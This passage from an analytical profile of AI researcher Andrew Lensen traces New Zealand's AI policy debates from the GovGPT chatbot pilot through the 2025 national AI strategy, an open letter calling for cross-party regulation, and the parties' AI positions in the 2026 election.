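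That afternoon, Lensen sent Collins a request under the Official Information Act, which he published as *GovGPT Project*. He asked for the advice she had received, the technical designs, the contracts and any assessments of privacy or other risks. Her office transferred most of the request to Callaghan Innovation. It kept the part about advice to the minister and took an extra ten working days for it. When Lensen asked why, the office said it had to consult two government departments. Callaghan Innovation sent him documents including an impact assessment and an outline of the design.

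The documents also included an excerpt from *GovGPT FAQs*, which undercuts what the agency had told the public. The day after the launch, the agency's chief executive, Stefan Korn, claimed in RNZ's *Government chatbot 'ringfenced' to specific websites* (2024) that GovGPT could not make anything up, noting that it could read only about ten websites and gave a link for each answer. But a language model can still misreport a page it has retrieved. The FAQs describe the restriction more cautiously, as a "mitigation" for false answers, and promise a compulsory warning about the limits of AI models.

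Lensen commented on GovGPT in the media on 13 September 2024 and 1 April 2025. His university profile gives only the titles of these items, and the second is "GovGPT legacy and private offerings". The pilot had closed by April 2025. Interest.co.nz's *Launched in September last year, the Government's AI chatbot for business, GovGPT* reports that Collins and Callaghan Innovation both said they had always meant it to be short. The "private offerings" probably included a free replacement from the Auckland company ASI Solutions, whose country manager promoted it in Vickery's *The original Callaghan Innovation developed GovGPT is no longer available*.

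In July 2025, Lensen gave a radio interview about Project Vend, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The experiment "went awry", according to the summary of RNZ's *AI business managers 'optimistic still' after Project Vend* (2025). The summary doesn't report Lensen's views or make clear whether "optimistic still" is a quote from him.

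### The national AI strategy

The AI strategy that Lensen had hoped for in 2023 came out in July 2025. In the foreword to MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Shane Reti, by then the minister for science, innovation and technology, wrote that New Zealand had been the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without an AI strategy. He cited an estimate from Microsoft, which sells generative AI, that the technology could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP.

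The strategy's aim is to get businesses to use AI rather than to build large models in New Zealand. MBIE reasoned that building them can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and favours big countries and companies, while adopting them would raise productivity sooner. It saw the most room for growth among small and medium businesses, 68% of which had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. The comparable figure for Australia was 38%. The ministry identified four barriers and a response to each:

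| Barrier | Evidence MBIE gave | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the rules | "Some businesses" perceive it; no figure | Stable policy based on existing law |
| Complexity, ethics and risk | Concerns that businesses had raised | Voluntary guidance |
| Poor understanding of AI | 97% of workers had heard of AI; 34% could clearly explain it | Publishing the strategy |
| Lack of skills | 43% of non-users gave it as their main reason | Education, training and business mentors |

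The government took a light-touch approach to AI, relying on existing laws and principles rather than a new AI law. Businesses hold back when they don't know how current laws apply to AI or what new duties may follow, so the government promised them stable rules. It argued that laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already cover AI because they are based on general principles rather than specific technologies. Ministers could update those laws if new risks appeared. The government also adopted the OECD's AI principles, which include fairness, transparency and accountability, but held that these required no extra regulation.

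In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, Lensen replied that there weren't many barriers to begin with. MBIE's evidence gives him some support, since it includes figures for poor understanding and missing skills but not for fear of regulation. He also pointed out that the government was offering companies no new money to build AI products. Most of the funding in the strategy came from existing programmes or the 2025 budget, including $213 million for tuition and training subsidies across the tertiary sector, which Lensen described as more underfunded than ever. Wellington's Master of AI, part of the programme he directs, was one of the courses MBIE cited as evidence of growing skills.

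Adrian Clark of the University of Canterbury was more favourable in the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*. He called the focus on adoption sensible and agreed that New Zealand should not try to compete with large companies in generative AI, though he thought it could compete in other AI research. But he too wanted more detail on how the government would respond to worries about ethics and jobs.

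### Would existing law be enough?

Lensen's main objection was legal. He told the Science Media Centre that the government had all but ruled out new legislation, and that principles were "not nearly sufficient" without clear laws and well-resourced enforcement. He thought the 42-page guidance for businesses had useful material on bias, accuracy and human oversight, but companies were free to ignore it. Collin Bjork of Massey University made a similar criticism, calling the strategy a "nothing burger" and saying that part of the existing law was out of date.

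Lensen exaggerated when he summarised the regulatory guidance as "we won't regulate", because MBIE committed the government to updating legislation where AI creates new risks. But MBIE named no law it planned to change and set no timetable, so businesses and citizens could not tell what would prompt a change. Lensen and the government also agreed on more than the argument suggests. In the 2023 podcast, he had favoured rules that do not depend on a particular technology, and had called New Zealand's privacy laws pretty good by world standards. But he complained that they were still behind where they should be, and that nobody knew whether they gave people a right to an explanation of an AI system's decision.

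He also accused the government of being "essentially silent" on several harms, including deepfakes, biased decisions about jobs and loans, the loss of creative work and attempts to mislead voters. The charge is accurate on deepfakes and elections. MBIE mentioned bias and human oversight, but as concerns that might discourage businesses, and pointed to the voluntary guidance. It also noted creative workers' fears about their work being scraped to train AI, and promised to monitor developments abroad.

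### Māori and imported systems

Lensen objected that the strategy never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the Crown. He gave the example of a healthcare system from the United States and asked how there could be no guidance on checking and adapting it for New Zealand's population.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in AI governance, reached a different conclusion in the same set of comments. He counted tens of references to Māori, their data and their customs across the strategy documents. He argued that together these amounted to the Treaty's principles and gave Māori fair consideration. He added that other laws and agreements protect Māori rights even when a strategy leaves them out.

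MBIE responds most fully in a case study on cultural intellectual property. There it acknowledges the danger that developers will train models on Māori knowledge without consent, and reports that Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, was looking at ways to prevent commercial misuse. This covers part of what Lensen had asked for in 2023, but not his hospital example, because consent to the use of Māori knowledge would not ensure that an imported system works as well for Māori patients as for others.

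### The European alternative

As an alternative, Lensen proposed risk-based regulation on the European model, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The EU bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their daily behaviour. High-risk uses, including those in employment and transport infrastructure, require risk assessments and human oversight. Most other applications face few obligations. Lensen therefore expected little loss of productivity except where companies were doing something risky.

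Lensen and the government also disagreed about how to win public acceptance of AI. MBIE expected the government's open support for AI to increase acceptance. Lensen cited a survey that ranked New Zealand third from last among 47 countries for trust in AI, and another that found 66% of New Zealanders were nervous about its effects. He suggested that those people might think it worth slowing down to get risky uses right. Neither he nor MBIE offered evidence on which approach would persuade New Zealanders.

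The comment to the Science Media Centre included a declaration that Lensen was co-director of his consultancy, LensenMcGavin AI, which could gain work from stricter rules. In his article, Lensen also praised the EU for resisting lobbying to delay its AI Act, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

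## Campaigning for AI regulation, September 2025 to December 2026

In September 2025, Lensen moved from commenting on AI policy to campaigning to change it. He wrote an open letter with Chris McGavin, his fellow director at the consultancy LensenMcGavin AI, and Cassandra Mudgway, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Canterbury. More than 20 AI experts had signed the letter when it was published on 1 September.

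### The open letter

The authors wrote to the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and the leader of the opposition, Chris Hipkins, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*, but according to The Spinoff's *You can trace NZ's lack of AI regulation* (2026), they wrote to the heads of all the major parties. They asked for a national AI oversight body and risk-based regulation, which Lensen had already proposed in July. They now wanted the parties to agree on the regulation. New Zealand votes every three years, so rules that both main parties support would probably last longer than rules that one government passes alone.

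The letter's case for regulation rested on low public trust in AI and the harm AI could do. Michael Daubs, a media lecturer at the University of Otago who signed the letter, said the harms included fabricated answers, gender and racial bias, and breaches of privacy. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Lensen added deepfakes, fraud, carbon emissions, the loss of intellectual property and interference with democracy. He said people asked him about the latest harms almost daily. He gave no figures for the scale of these harms.

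Mudgway made the most specific argument, about sexual images of real people that AI creates without their consent. New Zealand's criminal offence of intimate visual recording requires the victim to have been somewhere with a reasonable expectation of privacy, but a deepfake shows an event that never happened, so there is no such place. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 can deal with some abusive material after the fact, but it predates generative AI and is poorly suited to tools that repeat the abuse across hundreds of accounts. Mudgway also asked who the offender is when a chatbot has a sexual conversation with a child.

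Laura McClure, an MP for Act, one of the three governing parties, already had a bill to make such deepfakes a crime. By November 2025 Parliament's ballot had selected it for debate, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025). The bill supports Mudgway's view that the law had a gap, but also suggests that Parliament could close it without a general AI law.

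The letter had more than 500 signatories in early November, including the Green Party's co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson, and more than 800 by 10 February 2026. Anyone could sign, so the later totals measure public support more than expert opinion. The online form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, asked for a name and whether the person was signing for an organisation, and an email address was optional.

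### What the supporters wanted

The supporters agreed on the two requests but had different ideas about the law. Lensen told the Science Media Centre that the EU AI Act and Australia's work were a good starting point, but that New Zealand didn't need anything so complex. Two months later he suggested updating existing laws, including the Bill of Rights Act, the Fair Trading Act, copyright law and the Official Information Act, which lets people find out why an agency made a decision about them. Lensen argued that this right loses much of its value if an AI system made the decision and can't explain it. In 2023 he had wanted a single general law giving people a right to an explanation.

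McGavin was open to either a new act or a revision of existing law. He recommended the EU and Australian models but warned against copying another country's rules, because he thought New Zealand's should give weight to the Treaty of Waitangi and Māori data sovereignty. The Australian model he meant was a set of proposed "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI. Lisa Given of RMIT University said in the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia’s ‘Office of AI’?* that the Australian government had since abandoned its plan to regulate high-risk uses.

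Ali Knott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Lensen's university, signed the letter but saw no need for a New Zealand AI act to govern how multinational companies develop their systems. He thought groups of countries, including New Zealand, could do that better. He wanted national law to cover how people use AI in New Zealand, and a national body to identify where AI changes the effect of other laws.

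His example was a bill to make search companies negotiate payment with local news publishers. Google had since begun putting AI summaries above its search results. The summaries draw on news stories and give readers less reason to visit the publishers' sites, which made the bill more important. Knott said neither side of Parliament had properly recognised this.

Lensen and Knott disagreed less than it first appears, because Lensen's examples, such as facial recognition and biased medical tools, mostly concern the use of AI, which Knott also wanted New Zealand law to cover. They differed more on what the new national AI oversight body would do. Knott described a body that coordinates policy and represents the country abroad. Strict rules for risky uses would also need someone to investigate complaints and impose penalties, and the supporters did not say in their comments whether the body would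 have those powers.

### Would regulation deter companies?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland who signed the letter, raised the standard objection to such rules. He warned that AI companies may leave strict countries for permissive ones, much as companies move to places with low taxes.

McGavin replied to this kind of argument that New Zealand's lack of regulatory certainty had "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it". Olivia Erdelyi of the University of Canterbury, another signatory, agreed that legal uncertainty was holding back the use of AI and said studies showed this, without naming any. RAISE, the research consortium in which Lensen is Initiative Lead, makes the same case in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for a Smart Economy*, saying that clear boundaries let companies develop products with confidence. It also says that its leadership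 "spearheaded" the letter.

The government had used the same argument in its July 2025 strategy to reach the opposite conclusion, promising certainty by not passing a new law. Neither side measured the cost of uncertainty over the rules. A promise not to legislate can reassure companies only while they expect the government to keep it, and this is the strongest reason for the cross-party agreement requested in the letter.

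Yuvaraj's warning applies mainly to companies that can choose where to build AI. A company selling software to a New Zealand hospital can't avoid the hospital's rules by moving abroad, though it could decide that the market is too small to bother with. To address this, Lensen suggested in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* in August 2026 that New Zealand align with Australia or the EU, so that large companies could follow rules they already knew. "We can copy their homework," he said, although he too wanted local provisions for the Treaty, data sovereignty and bias against particular groups. Each added provision would reduce the benefit of alignment to companies.

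### A declared interest

Lensen again declared his role in LensenMcGavin AI when he commented on the letter. The firm could gain from stricter rules, so readers have reason to check his arguments against other evidence. But the declaration does not show that the firm shaped his views. He was already asking for new laws in 2023, more than a year before the consultancy opened, and many of the academics who signed the letter had no stake in the firm. Oddly, the Science Media Centre listed McGavin as having no conflict of interest, although he had the same interest as Lensen. McGavin's position as the firm's director did appear beside his name.

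### The government keeps its approach

The government did not take up the call for a general AI law. In November 2025, Lensen complained of a "she'll be right" attitude among politicians and feared that it would take a terrible case, such as mass fraud or the sexual abuse of children, to change it. In August 2026, a spokesperson for National, the main governing party, told The Spinoff that it had tried to reduce barriers to using AI, give clear guidance on the rules and promote responsible use. Those are the aims of the 2025 strategy.

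Knott saw more progress. In July 2026 he pointed out that the government was bringing its digital services together in one agency and setting up a centre of AI expertise within a new technology institute. He thought these could supply much of what a national AI office would need. He declared an interest as a member of a group applying for government AI research funding.

### An award and a proposed pledge

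On 26 March 2026, Lensen won a Critic and Conscience of Society Award. The award honours the role of critic and conscience of society, which the Education and Training Act 2020 gives academics. The Gama Foundation, a philanthropic trust, funds the award, which began in 2017. The other winner in 2026 was Rod McNaughton, a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Auckland.

Universities New Zealand's *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship* (2026) praised Lensen for questioning the uncritical rush to adopt AI and for calling for transparent decisions and ethical standards. It also said, without naming or quoting them, that several politicians had credited his research and commentary with informing their thinking on AI policy. His clearest public link to politicians is that the Greens' co-leaders signed his letter, though they may already have held the same views.

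The next month, Scoop's *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* cited the letter as an alternative to relying on a patchwork of existing laws. The Christchurch Call is a pledge by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist and violent extremist content from the internet. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, persuaded them to make it in 2019, two months after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the attack on Facebook.

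The article argues that consumers have little say in how AI products develop or whom they serve, and that New Zealand could have an influence despite its size. The Christchurch Call is good evidence that a small country can get large companies to take part in such an effort. But it had a narrow target that its supporters already agreed was harmful, and there is much less agreement on what makes an AI system fair. The Call is also voluntary. Lensen had criticised the government's AI guidance for businesses because companies were free to ignore it, and a similar pledge on AI would have the same weakness.

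### Slowing AI down

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for international cooperation to slow the technology's development. Lensen told Tribe he would "love to see" a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in the current political climate. He thought the international AI summits in Britain, Seoul and Paris had not brought the systemic change needed. He wanted New Zealand to work with other medium-sized powers, as Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested at Davos that year.

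Lensen compared the problem with two environmental treaties. He said the Paris Agreement had missed its aim of keeping global warming within 1.5°C. The Montreal Protocol had protected the ozone layer, but the harmful chemicals had a clear alternative and acting cost much less.

The comparison is useful, but he simplified both treaties. When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, chemical companies were still developing substitutes for some major uses, including refrigeration, and the treaty gave them a reason to finish. It also set binding limits and restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that did not join. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement's 1.5°C goal refers to a long-term average, so exceeding 1.5°C in 2024 did not by itself mean that the goal had failed, although the world was on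 course to miss it.

The two treaties therefore differ in design as well as cost. An AI agreement could borrow from Montreal's design, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips and models, just as a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. But no substitute offers governments the military and economic advantages of advanced AI, which supports Lensen's pessimism.

In Mitchell (2026), *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, Mudgway also expected a global agreement to be difficult, but noted that countries had agreed to limit nuclear technology in similarly tense times. Her main worry was that a debate about future models would draw attention away from harms that existing models cause, such as sexualised deepfakes.

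Lensen rejected both the idea that AI will certainly make humans extinct and the idea that the whole subject is hype. He suspected that technology companies might be promoting talk of extinction to market their products and keep out competitors. In 2023 he had accused executives of scaremongering about an AI takeover and had preferred to discuss the next five years. He now proposed an AI institute that would deal with "existing and emerging or existential" harms, a wider range than he had emphasised before.

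He said the institute should oversee and govern the use of AI in New Zealand and give the country a voice in international talks. That sounds close to the national AI oversight body in his 2025 letter, but he gave Australia's institute as a model. AI safety institutes in other countries mostly test models and advise governments, and generally cannot order a company to change its product. New Zealand would have to decide whether it wanted a centre of expertise, a regulator or both.

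### The 2026 election

AI became an election issue late. In July 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI to coordinate policy across his government. Lensen told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand had little political leadership by comparison, since no major party had released a separate AI policy. He also asked why the country was allowing an AI data centre in Southland that he said would raise power prices, use drinking water and send its profits overseas. Industry leaders responded to such concerns by saying that newer cooling systems use far less water and that long-term contracts with data centres help pay for new power stations. No rule required developers to use those cooling systems or protect other electricity users.

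On 26 July the Greens called for a one-year pause on new AI data centres. Swarbrick argued in *Call for one-year pause on consenting new AI data centres* (2026) that councils could approve them without community input. Luxon called the idea "alarmist", according to 1News' *Greens push to pause big data centre consents, PM calls it 'alarmist'* (2026). Less than three weeks later, National announced that new data centres would have to come with new electricity generation. In *Nat’s rushed data centre policy fails people and planet* (2026), Swarbrick welcomed the admission that rules were needed but objected that the new generation did not have to be renewable.

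In early August, Lensen called a New Zealand version of Australia's office an "obvious" and cheap first step. Labour promised one on 9 September. In *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, the party proposed an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under a senior minister and paid for from existing resources. It would:

- coordinate AI policy across government
- write standards for responsible use and for government purchasing
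- plan for changes in the workforce
- look out for new risks

Labour also promised an online safety regulator, a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography, a system for paying creators whose work AI uses, and human accountability for government decisions about access to services. Data centres would have to secure their own renewable power.

This matches some of the requests in Lensen's letter, but the plan does not mention him or the letter. Labour promised "proportionate" regulation and a review of existing laws, without committing to an AI act or a cross-party process. The Office of AI would coordinate and set standards, but its listed duties do not include investigating or penalising companies.

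New Zealand voted on 7 November. The table shows the parties' final seats, which MacManus (2026) reported in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, and their positions on AI. Several of the positions come from the parties' pre-election answers in the Science Media Centre's *2026 Election Q&A* (2026).

| Party | Seats | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | Light-touch approach; new power generation to accompany data centres |
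| Labour | 36 | Office of AI, online safety regulator and rules for data centres |
| Greens | 17 | One-year pause on new AI data centres; public register of government AI use |
| Act | 13 | Would not say in August whether it would release an AI policy |
| New Zealand First | 12 | Consumer protection without stifling innovation; public agencies to store personal data in New Zealand |
| Opportunity | 7 | "Robust" regulation that can adapt quickly |
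| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | Did not answer the Science Media Centre by its deadline |

The governing coalition of National, Act and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, too few to govern even with Opportunity's seven. Labour therefore has no clear way to set up its Office of AI unless another party adopts the idea.

Opportunity, a centrist party with seven seats, holds the balance of power. It told the Science Media Centre that it wanted AI regulation to cover privacy, data sovereignty, copyright and cybersecurity, a position closer to Lensen's than to National's. However, it can't expect to win every point with so few seats, and its answer did not include a national AI oversight body.

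Luxon had promised during the campaign not to work with Opportunity, but he met its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November for talks that his office called "constructive". In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. In early December Luxon was still caretaker prime minister, and the parties' AI plans were on hold during the coalition talks.
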